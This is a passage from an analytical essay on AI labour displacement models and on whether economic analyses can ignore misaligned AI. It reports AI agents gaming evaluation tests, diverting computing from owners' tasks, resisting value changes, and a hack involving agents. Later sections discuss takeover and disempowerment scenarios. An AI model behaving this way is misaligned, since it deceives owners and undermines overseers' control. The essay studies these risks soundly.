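All these models assume that somebody buys whatever the economy produces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) drop that assumption in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They argue that firms can automate so much that they damage their own sales, and will do so even if they foresee the damage.

The model has one industry with several identical firms, each of which decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Firms start with the easiest tasks, and each further task costs more to integrate. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of the lost income through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by 0.7 and the industry's sales by 0.35.

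If there are five firms, the loss of sales spreads evenly across them. A firm that automates a task saves 0.7 and loses only 0.07 in sales, while its four competitors lose the other 0.28 between them. In general, each firm automates a fraction of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) / k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of firms and k is a measure of how quickly integration costs rise. With k at 1, the five firms each automate 63 per cent of their tasks. If they acted together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the full 0.35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

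| | Tasks automated | Gain in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Workers' income, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Firms maximise joint profit | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| Five firms compete | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Very many firms compete | 70% | 0% | 51% |

By competing, the five firms lose nearly two-thirds of the profit they could have gained, and workers lose another fifth of their original income. With very many firms, the gain in profit disappears. Talking to each other doesn't help, because whatever the other four do, each firm makes more money by automating 63 per cent of its tasks than by holding back, so it would profit from breaking any promise to hold back.

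Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. A universal basic income leaves the automation rate at 63 per cent, because a firm receives its share of the extra spending whether it automates or not. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the rate either, because the choice that maximises a firm's profit before tax also maximises its profit after tax. Giving workers a share of profits lowers the rate a little, but only to 58 per cent even if firms handed over all their profits. If four of the five firms managed to stick to an agreement on automation, those four would automate at a rate of 42 per cent.

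If retraining let displaced workers recover 60 per cent of their income instead of 30, the five firms would automate slightly more, at 66 per cent, but the rate that maximised their joint profit would rise by more, to 50 per cent. The gap between the two rates would shrink because each layoff would do less damage to sales.

The paper favours a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the task imposes on other firms. In this example the tax is 0.28, which nearly doubles the cost of using AI and lowers the automation rate to exactly 35 per cent. The government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. By the paper's formula, the excess automation also disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income, so the abstract goes too far in claiming that only such a tax can eliminate it.

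The model is a clear account of how competition can make each firm do something that harms all of them. How well it applies to a real economy depends on several simplifications.

In the basic version, AI only cuts costs and produces nothing extra. All the firms sell exactly as much as before, so they lose revenue only because prices fall. Their customers save the same amount, but the paper's totals leave those savings out, which seriously weakens its claim that excess automation is pure waste. An extension allows AI to produce more than a worker would. Each firm then automates further in the hope of winning customers from the others, but because they all do so, none succeeds. The excess automation grows, though the paper acknowledges that its measure, which counts money, understates the benefit of cheaper goods.

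The owners in the basic version also spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, the five firms would automate 58 per cent. Across a whole economy, owners either spend their profits or invest them, and building data centres creates demand and jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry makes their estimate conservative, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. But the owners' money also goes to other industries, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

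The result depends heavily on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. To show that they rarely recover all of it, the paper cites a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, which found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania lost about a quarter of their earnings in the long run. If workers recover about three-quarters of their income, the five firms would automate about 68 per cent of their tasks when 58 per cent would be best for them, an excess of 10 percentage points instead of 28. A wave of AI layoffs could leave workers worse off than the Pennsylvanians, since so many people would be looking for work at once, but nobody has shown that they would recover as little as 30 per cent.

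In the most extreme version of the trap, every firm replaces all its workers, although all the firms would have made more money by replacing none. This can happen only if AI saves less per task than the industry loses in sales, which means AI cannot be much cheaper than people. If AI were nearly free and easy to install, firms would still replace all their workers, but doing so would maximise their joint profit.

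### Reasons the process may stall

The principle of comparative advantage, often raised as an objection to fears of displacement, is that humans and AI both gain when each specialises in what it does comparatively well, even if AI is better at everything. This is a good reason to expect that people will still have something to sell, but it doesn't determine how much they will be paid. Korinek points out that horses have always had a comparative advantage over humans in some tasks, but the combustion engine still destroyed most of their economic value. Restrepo adds that specialisation can't continue indefinitely between a fixed number of people and an ever-growing stock of computing, because any essential task reserved for people would soon hold up the rest of the economy.

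Korinek and Suh accept that new kinds of work have always appeared, but they doubt that this would protect workers from AGI. Their example is prompt engineering, a new job that consisted of old activities: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do all the activities that make up a new job, it can do that job as soon as it appears.

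The search for profit doesn't push workers out of jobs where the customer wants a human being. Korinek lists sport, religion and some kinds of care, as well as posts such as judge and legislator that the law reserves for people. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough work of this kind would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But reserving work for people reduces output. If a government slowed automation to maximise wage growth, the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have had.

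Cheaper goods would also reduce the harm from displacement. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan compares two futures. In one, a few AI companies charge high prices and keep most of the gains. In the other, many similar systems compete, AI is cheap, and the firms that use it cut their own prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere. He thinks current trends favour the second. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that competition makes things worse, but they mean competition among the companies that buy AI rather than those that sell it, so they and Rajan could both be right.

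Lower prices help people only if the things they need get cheaper. Korinek notes that not all prices can fall relative to each other. Computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper compared with housing, energy and food. A claims handler on half pay might get cheaper insurance and still be unable to pay the rent.

Adoption could also be slow. Rajan notes that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s. The need for physical work could delay displacement too. A model excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) divides the economy into intelligence work and physical work, each of which needs the other. Because AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, it takes over intelligence work first and people move to physical jobs. Extra intelligence then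 adds less and less, however quickly AI improves. In the main simulation, wages rise before they fall.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies the same idea to Restrepo's economy. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are much harder for machines than mathematics or logic. In Bara's example, output depends equally on thinking and physical work, automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of thinking, and computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. AI takes over the thinking after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls from 100 to 50 per cent. It stays there until about year 92, when AI takes over the physical work too and the labour share falls to zero.

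The 80-year delay comes mostly from the assumed growth rate. If computing doubled every year, the physical work would last about 27 years in the same example. Bara proves that the labour share stays above zero permanently only if computing stops growing or if machines can never do some essential physical task. If physical work is merely expensive to automate, the decline is only delayed, though a delay of a few decades would matter a great deal to people whose careers fell within it.

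Partial automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it removes. In *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. For accounting clerks these were the easier tasks, so the remaining job demanded more skill, paid better and employed fewer people. For inventory clerks they were the harder tasks, so pay fell and more people could do the work. The number of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to wages.

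If AI does the work that beginners used to do, people may earn less early in their careers and more once they are experienced. Most people would rather have money sooner, so some will choose other careers, and firms may later run short of experienced staff.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Some employers already attribute layoffs to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite press reports that Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and AI was a main stated reason in more than half the cases. These statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a company that hired too many people a few years ago would rather tell investors that it is ahead in AI than admit the mistake.

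Payroll records are more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

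For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, but the study found no effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

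The two results may be compatible. Most of the Danish workers already had jobs, and a study that follows them can miss graduates whom nobody hires. The American study can detect a drop in hiring, but AI's role in that drop is less certain, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on recruitment in the same years. Both studies also cover a period when most people used AI as a chatbot, before agents could do long pieces of work on their own.

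By October 2026 the overall picture had changed little. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes a labour market with "no big effects on employment", but with leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. No one has reported profits shrinking across an industry while its firms lay off large numbers of people, the pattern that would point to a layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the trap would require more and faster displacement than has happened so far.

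Imas and colleagues give two reasons not to be too reassured by this, both from worked examples that they do not intend as forecasts. In the first, an economy has twelve specialists and two coordinators, who help the others work together. Then AI arrives that is about as good as the average person. Teams of people with different skills still outperform it, so everyone stays employed and employment figures would show no change. But the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 as AI adds to supply and pushes down prices.

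In the second example, AI gradually gets better at coordinating with other copies of itself. For a long time all twelve specialists keep their jobs, because they work in all-human firms that can still compete. When AI-only firms become slightly cheaper, the human firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

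## Why an analysis can leave misaligned AI out

Restrepo's model of wages and the model of the layoff trap have no variable for an AI system's goals. Both describe AI by its cost and capabilities, and firms decide how to use it. Each is a restricted analysis, meaning a study of displacement that leaves misaligned AI out. Economists doing such an analysis may not mention misaligned AI, may assume that the world avoids a takeover, or may argue that people would lose out even if no AI system sought power.

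### Silence, assumption and sufficiency

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff-trap model, for example, no AI system can misbehave, but they don't list this among their assumptions. They cite research on how human oversight gets harder as AI improves, but treat it as one more sign that firms have strong reasons to automate.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how AI systems might take over the economy, then compares policies on the explicit assumption that this doesn't happen.

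*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that AI could leave people permanently powerless "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. The claim is a little weaker than it first sounds, because AI systems could still misbehave individually without coordinating.

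If researchers found strong evidence that an AI takeover was likely, Growiec and colleagues' results would still be correct, but they would describe a world we probably weren't going to live in. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also still hold, though preventing the takeover might become more urgent. The layoff-trap model would be harder to judge, because nobody has said which worlds it is meant to cover.

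### Who gets the income once AI can do the thinking

Growiec and colleagues ask how a government could spread the income from transformative AI, by which they mean AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In their economy, physical capital does the physical work, and people and AI software supply the instructions:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output. K is physical capital, including robots and computing hardware as well as ordinary machines. H is human thinking, and AI is the work of AI software. G combines H and AI into a total supply of instructions. F combines those instructions with capital, and neither is much use without the other.

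The results depend mostly on G. The paper's example is

S = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where S is the total supply of instructions, β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can stand in for people. If ω is below zero, AI is a tool that needs people to use it. If ω is between zero and one, AI can do all the essential thinking alone.

For example, suppose β is one half, there is 100 times as much AI work as human work, and each earns what it contributes. People receive 99 per cent of the income paid for instructions if ω is −1, because their work is scarce, but AI receives 99 per cent if ω is 1.

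In the intermediate case, AI can do some essential tasks and people must do the others. Workers move to the tasks that still need them, where they are scarce and well paid. AI software's share of total income rises for a while and then shrinks, so labour keeps a substantial share in the long run.

Once AI can do every essential task, the shares of income going to labour and to AI software both fall towards zero. The software's owners can copy it onto all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input and the share going to physical capital approaches 100 per cent.

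Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients, which are 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

They then describe two ways people could lose the income altogether. In a "dual human–TAI economy", AI systems control their own earnings, either because managers under competitive pressure handed over control or because the systems seized it. The systems respect human property but accumulate machines of their own, until people own a negligible share of capital. In a "TAI economy", the systems ignore property rights and take everything. The AI then decides what income people receive, if any.

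Growiec and colleagues leave this last scenario out of their comparison of policies. They don't appear to think the risk is small, since two of them, Growiec and Prettner, published a separate paper on existential risk and economic growth in the same year.

### Which policies work if AI stays obedient

Growiec and colleagues favour two policies: universal basic capital, which gives everybody a share in the income from capital, and a universal basic income paid for by taxing capital. An invented economy of ten people, in which wages have fallen to almost nothing, shows why. One person owns all the machines, which earn $990,000 a year, and all the AI software, which earns $10,000.

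| Policy | Owner's income | Income of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Everybody gets an equal share in 40% of the machines | $643,600 | $39,600 |
| 40% tax on income from machines, paid out equally | $643,600 | $39,600 |
| 40% tax on income from AI software, paid out equally | $996,400 | $400 |

The tax on AI software resembles a token tax, a charge for using AI models (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes). Such a tax could work well at first because few people own AI companies, but it becomes ineffective later because software earns so little of total income.

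Basic capital and the tax on machines give everyone the same income in this example, but they create different incentives. If the machines' earnings double, people with shares in them automatically get twice as much. A basic income keeps up only if the government ties it to income from capital, and the owner has an incentive to lobby against that, hide the machines' earnings or move the machines abroad. Growiec and colleagues add that nobody should be able to sell their basic capital, because ownership could otherwise become concentrated again.

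The other taxes in the comparison are less reliable. A land tax is hard to escape, but less than 5 per cent of income currently goes to natural resources. A consumption tax could raise much of the needed revenue during the transition, but it would miss anything AI systems used for purposes other than human consumption.

These findings are compatible with the layoff-trap model, in which neither a basic income nor a tax on profits slows automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to reduce excess automation, while Growiec and colleagues take full automation as given and want to share the proceeds.

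The ranking relies on capital's share approaching 100 per cent, which happens only if the supply of instructions keeps outgrowing the supply of hardware. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. By their formulas, capital's share would then settle below 100 per cent, and a token tax would keep some of its value.

### The argument for leaving misaligned AI out

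The case for a restricted analysis has four premises:

1. Cheap substitutes for workers, together with the search for profit, are enough to cause displacement.
2. Displacement would therefore happen even if every AI system did what its operator wanted. Predicting it does not require the most contested claim about AI, which is that AI systems will seek power against their makers' wishes.
3. Economists can isolate the market process without distorting it.
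4. Isolating it gives them quantities they can measure, policies that governments already understand, and an audience that rejects stories about AI takeover.

The tomato harvester is good evidence for the first premise, since it replaced thousands of workers without having any goals. But that premise is only about displacement, and marginalisation of labour requires more. In Growiec and colleagues' own framework, labour keeps a substantial share of income as long as some essential task needs a person, however cheap AI becomes. Predicting marginalisation therefore requires claiming that AI will eventually do every essential task, and people dispute that claim too.

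### Would disobedient AI replace even more people?

Employers prefer systems that do what they are told, so even if obedient AI would put people out of work, it doesn't follow that disobedient AI would do so faster. The second premise therefore can't rest on that inference.

The insurer in the earlier example can pay $50,000 a year for a claims handler or $12,500 for software. If the software has learned to close claims quickly instead of correctly, its mistakes might cost $45,000 a year for each handler it replaces. If the insurer has to pay for those mistakes, the software costs $57,500 in total, so the handlers keep their jobs and misalignment has slowed displacement.

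An economist who assumes that AI is obedient is assuming something that makes displacement more likely. An analysis that leaves out misaligned AI does not rely on the claim that AI will seek power, but it does rely on the claim that AI will be reliable enough to employ. This second claim is also about alignment, though it is much more modest and already true for some tasks.

Firms may also use unreliable AI if other people bear the cost. Suppose $35,000 of the $45,000 falls on customers whose valid claims the software rejects and who never appeal. The software then costs the insurer $22,500, compared with $50,000 for a handler, so the insurer replaces the handler. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which firms keep the gains from automation while society bears the risk of rare disasters. The paper also warns against using AI to check AI, because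 both may miss the same errors and give firms false confidence.

Employers can avoid only the misalignment they notice, so frequent, visible failures are the most likely to protect jobs. A system that hid its goals and behaved well whenever anyone checked it would be as attractive to employers as an obedient one, and could replace just as many workers.

The second premise is sound if it means only that displacement doesn't require AI to seek power. It is a better basis for predicting displacement than for choosing policies. People would also lose their jobs in Growiec and colleagues' takeover scenario, but a tax on capital would achieve nothing if AI systems owned the capital and ignored the law. The researchers write that "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant" in that event.

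### When an omission is harmless

All economists leave things out of their analyses. In 1836 John Stuart Mill described political economy as treating people as if they cared about little besides wealth, leisure and immediate pleasures. Models of obedient AI go further and assume that machines have no goals of their own.

Philosophers of science call such assumptions idealisations when a scientist knows they are false and makes them for a purpose. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, compares them to the controls in a laboratory experiment, which hold some influences still so that the experimenter can observe another. But the same idealisation can express quite different claims. An economist who models a country without foreign trade might mean any of the following:

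- Trade is too small to affect the answer (negligibility).
- The model applies only to countries with very little trade (applicability).
- The problem is too hard to solve with trade included (tractability).
- A later version of the model will include trade (early step).

Mäki's list develops a distinction that Musgrave drew in *‘UNREAL ASSUMPTIONS’ IN ECONOMIC THEORY* (1981), replying to Milton Friedman's suggestion that significant theories tend to have unrealistic assumptions. Only a claim of negligibility means that the omission is harmless. Growiec and colleagues make a claim of applicability when they limit their conclusions to "a world with human-aligned transformative AI". Stating that limit is honest, but it is not evidence of how likely such a world is.

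An assumption that makes a problem solvable can distort the answer. *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005) discusses a method for measuring productivity that Robert Solow introduced in 1957. Solow counted any output growth he could not attribute to labour and capital as productivity growth. The calculation required firms' marginal costs (the cost of producing one more unit), which nobody could observe. He therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost. By this measure, productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later argued that the assumption had produced at least part of this pattern. If firms charge more than marginal cost, the method attributes too little of the extra output in a boom to labour and too much to productivity.

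Hindriks stresses that whether an omission is negligible also depends on the question. Galileo's law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum. It predicts the fall of a cannonball well enough for most purposes but is badly wrong for a feather, although both fall through the same air.

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, quoted in Rice's *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), proposed that an idealisation is harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference" to the predicted result. Growiec and colleagues' framework makes this test easy to apply because it includes a number for the fraction of capital that outsiders own. The outsiders can be foreigners or autonomous AI systems, since the local population loses the income either way.

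Suppose autonomous AI systems came to own half the machines in the ten-person economy, and the government could not tax their half. The labour share would still be close to zero, so leaving this possibility out would do no harm to a forecast of the labour share. But the tax on machines would pay each person $19,800 instead of $39,600, and if the systems owned 99 per cent of the machines, it would pay $396. Leaving the possibility out could therefore make a forecast of what people will have to live on far too high.

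Whether an analysis can leave misaligned AI out also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) shows that when the parts of a system affect each other only weakly, each part behaves almost independently in the short run, but the weak effects add up in the long run. Suppose AI systems divert 1 per cent of human-owned capital to their own purposes each year, and people do not replace it. A forecast of next year's layoffs can ignore the loss, because people still have 99 per cent of the capital after one year, but after 50 years they have only about 60 per cent.

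Rice raises the deeper objection that many of the best scientific models cannot be described as accurate where it matters and false only where it doesn't. That description requires the real system to divide into relevant and irrelevant parts, the model to divide into accurate and inaccurate parts, and the accurate parts of the model to match the relevant parts of the system.

An economy with transformative AI may not meet these conditions either. Growiec and colleagues suggest that pressure to increase profits and market share might lead managers to give AI systems control over earnings. The same pressure leads firms to replace workers. If so, AI control over earnings, which the restricted analysis leaves out, grows along with the replacement of workers, which it studies, and the link that was weak in the previous example gets stronger each year.

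This is a serious problem for the third premise, but it doesn't make restricted models useless. Rice thinks that a thoroughly distorted model can still show how one thing depends on another. Scientists can also check an idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026), using examples from physics, distinguish checks within a model, between models, and through measurement. An economist studying displacement could vary the fraction of capital that AI systems own, compare the results with those of a model in which AI has goals, or measure how often AI agents spend their owners' money on something the owners did not want.

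A model can also leave out more if it is only meant to show how something could happen. Mäki discusses Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which neighbourhoods become racially segregated although nobody in the model wants segregation. The model leaves out house prices, incomes and zoning, so it can't establish why a particular city is segregated, but it does identify one way segregation could arise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly describe their contribution as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis", so they don't need to show that misaligned AI is negligible.

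A model of an economy with obedient AI could also serve as a benchmark. Mäki's example is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming around a single town on a flat plain, where land use forms rings. Real land use departs from this pattern, and geographers can use the differences to study the effects of rivers, mountains and other towns. Similarly, if highly automated firms earned much less for their owners than the obedient-AI model predicted, one possible explanation would be that their AI systems were using the money for something else.

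### What isolation buys

Displacement is easier to explain to people who reject takeover stories, though not all economists are so hard to persuade. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews research on AI and growth, and describes a separate group of models in which the risk of catastrophe affects how fast a society should choose to grow. An audience's doubts about takeover are a reason to leave it out of a paper, but not evidence that it is unlikely.

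Easier measurement is a more substantial benefit of leaving misaligned AI out. Statistical agencies already publish figures on wages, wealth and the labour share, but none publishes a comparable figure for how close AI systems are to taking power. Growiec and colleagues make only limited use of this advantage because they leave people's preferences and market structure unspecified. A government could therefore use their framework to identify which policies would reduce inequality, but not to estimate by how much.

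Figures for growth and inequality could also look reassuring while people were losing control. In the dual economy, growth accelerates as the AI systems accumulate machines. Growiec and colleagues think inequality among people might decline after an initial rise, since people would be left with a stagnant economy of their own. A government that watched only these figures might conclude that its policies were working.

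Perhaps the best reason to analyse the market process separately is that the policies for dealing with it are familiar. Governments have long taxed capital and know the main difficulty, that owners move it to wherever taxes are lower. Growiec and colleagues report one proposal for dealing with this by basing each company's contribution to a basic capital fund on its sales within the country. No country has permanently adopted a universal basic income, but officials could at least design one without first agreeing on whether AI might seek power.

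Considering misaligned AI might lead to a different choice of policy. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to cap the total production of robots and computing hardware. Governments would auction permits to build them and share the revenue among citizens. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, this amounts to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but is harder to evade. A cap would also limit the hardware available to AI systems that might try to take over, but an analysis that assumes no takeover would not count this benefit.

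## What is lost by leaving misaligned AI out

Many analyses that leave out misaligned AI, like the layoff-trap model, take for granted that AI does the work its owner intends. They also tend to assume that no disaster interrupts economic growth, and that systems able to do every job never use those abilities to seize power.

A small error in the first assumption may not change a forecast much. Wages and output in Restrepo's model economy depend on the total stock of computing. If AI agents spent a tenth of it on something their owners didn't want, the economy would behave as though it had a tenth less. With computing doubling every year, that would set the economy back by less than two months.

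Assuming that no disaster will happen matters more over long periods. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster that wrecks the economy, a forecast of wages in 30 years' time has only a 55 per cent chance of applying. Economists can leave out wars and asteroids without making their forecasts worse, as long as those risks are small and unrelated to wages. But the risk from misaligned AI may rise with the amount of work that AI does. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) similarly argues that the world in which AI raises living standards most is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence.

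### What AI could do if it could do every job

An AI takeover is most feasible in the scenario with the most displacement. "Every job" includes the work of soldiers, police officers, civil servants, the engineers who maintain AI systems and the researchers who design new ones. AI that can replace all of these people can also fight, give orders, run a tax office and build its own successor. If firms and governments use it for those jobs, it will have access to weapons, public money and data centres.

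Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further by counting managerial, political and military decisions among the tasks an economy needs in order to produce anything. If people keep making those decisions, they slow everything else down, so the fastest growth is possible only if AI makes the decisions instead. They call this a takeover even if people agree to it to cut costs. They expect it to be irreversible, because AI would keep improving much faster than people.

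Growiec and Prettner move too quickly from full automation to takeover. A company's board can meet four times a year without slowing its factories, and a parliament could probably keep control over war and taxes while giving up only a little growth. Growiec and Prettner expect competitors that drop such checks to force everyone else to follow, which is plausible for a trading firm but less so for a parliament.

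Even so, because displacement is linked to ability, an average figure for the risk can mislead. Suppose full automation has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060, and the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent if it arrives and zero if it doesn't. The overall risk is 5 per cent, but an economist who studies wages after full automation is studying only futures in which the risk is 10 per cent.

The usual reply is that being able to do something doesn't give a system a motive to do it. Most countries have an army that could overthrow the government, but most armies don't try. An AI system that can do a general's job might likewise do it faithfully. Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal supports this reply, because it implies that we can't tell from a system's abilities whether its goals are good or bad.

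Growiec and Prettner also treat ability and motive separately. They assign one probability to the arrival of transformative AI (p1), and another to a takeover if it arrives (p2). If it takes over, its goals may be misaligned (p3). If they start out right, it may still fail to correct them when circumstances change (p4). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

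If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. The total is almost the same, 20 per cent, if such AI is certain to arrive, p2 and p3 are each 30 per cent, and p4 is 50 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that two people can agree about the overall danger and disagree about where it comes from.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because people would have less protection than they have now. Software that sorts insurance claims can't seize power whatever its goals are, but once AI can do every job, people's safety depends much more on what those goals are. The comparison with armies is also too reassuring, because a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers, any of whom might refuse, while copies of one AI system would probably share the same faults.

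### Do AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them?

Pinter cites a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues documented AI agents in a controlled coding environment exploiting the tests meant to evaluate them. He also cites a 2026 paper on coding agents by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, whose title says that such agents "Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested".

Pinter also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on one narrow task could make it misbehave on others, and Wyse and colleagues (2025), who found that small changes in a prompt's wording altered how often this happened. Growiec and Prettner mention a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values.

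At least one serious incident has also happened outside a test. In July 2026, AI agents were involved in a hack that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pinter calls it a "painful reminder" that an agent's unauthorised actions can reach systems outside its own firm.

These findings are enough to reject the assumption that AI always does what its owner intends. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting plans to gain power, since a tendency that comes and goes with the wording of a prompt would be a poor basis for a plan that takes years. Experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour also can't show how common it is in ordinary use. Pinter suggests measuring how much of a firm's computing power its agents divert from the work their owners want, but he has no such data.

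### When agents divert some of the computing

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements who writes in a personal capacity, puts agents like the ones in those coding tests into an otherwise standard economy. His model works as follows:

1. A firm owns a fixed amount of computing, A, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent does useful work with some of it and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing the software the firm needs.
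2. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the computing.
3. The owner hires workers, who produce goods together with whatever useful computing the agent provides.
4. A disaster may then hit the whole economy and destroy part of its output. The more computing agents divert across all firms, the likelier the disaster.

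The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the useful computing, A − b. The fraction m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, allowing for a possible disaster. The parameter ψ is the agent's interest in its score, and b₀ determines how quickly diverting more computing stops improving that score.

Price changes limit how much computing the agent diverts from useful work. If agents at every software firm start spending more computing on tests, engineers have less useful computing to work with, so they become less valuable to employers and their wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then brings in more profit, because useful computing is scarcer and the engineers who work with it are cheaper. The agent's objective also includes profit, so it diverts less than it would have at the old wages. Workers bear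 part of the cost of this restraint through lower pay.

The risk of disaster weakens the discipline. A disaster would destroy profits, but Pinter assumes it would not affect the agents' scores. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the software never earns anything. Agents that expect a lot of diversion elsewhere also expect their firms to lose most of their profits, so they have less reason to do useful work.

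Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, and the same economy could settle at either of two levels of diversion. The table, derived from his formulas, shows output as a share of what the economy would produce without diversion or disaster.

| | Computing diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Output people can expect to keep |
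|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| High diversion | 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

The agents have the same goals in both rows and differ only in what they expect from each other. A small change in their goals could matter just as much. In this example ψ is 0.023. If ψ were below about 0.017, agents would divert nothing, although they would still value their scores. If it were above about 0.027, the low-diversion outcome would disappear.

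In another of Pinter's examples, AI replaces workers and the labour share falls from 65 to 55 per cent, while the amount of computing stays the same. Output rises by 5 per cent and wages fall by 11 per cent, but diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of computing. Wages restrain the agents less than before, but useful work is more profitable because AI can do more of the tasks. Displacement can therefore reduce diversion, although firms may respond by installing more computing, which could cancel the improvement.

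Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of computing, that the chance of a disaster over a year is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and that there is no high-diversion outcome. Two of their 36 scenarios imply much larger chances of disaster, about 68 and 83 per cent. Language models' answers are weak evidence of how often AI misbehaves. The low diversion figures also come mostly from these answers, since the economic model adds at most 0.13 percentage points.

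Pinter's AI agents are less threatening than the ones that worry Bostrom and Russell. They value their owners' profits and accumulate nothing for themselves. After a disaster, people still receive all the remaining wages and dividends. The model therefore replaces the assumptions that AI does what its owner wants and that no disaster interrupts growth, but it doesn't include AI seizing power.

### Machines that copy themselves

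Pinter holds the agents' goals fixed, but in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the mix of goals changes because some machines spread faster than others. Each machine in their economy produces consumer goods and new machines that run copies of its software. In an efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement.

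If buyers can see exactly how each machine works, the market can deal with such errors. A machine that makes too many machines and too few goods sells for a low price, firms supply it with less electricity, and its line doesn't spread.

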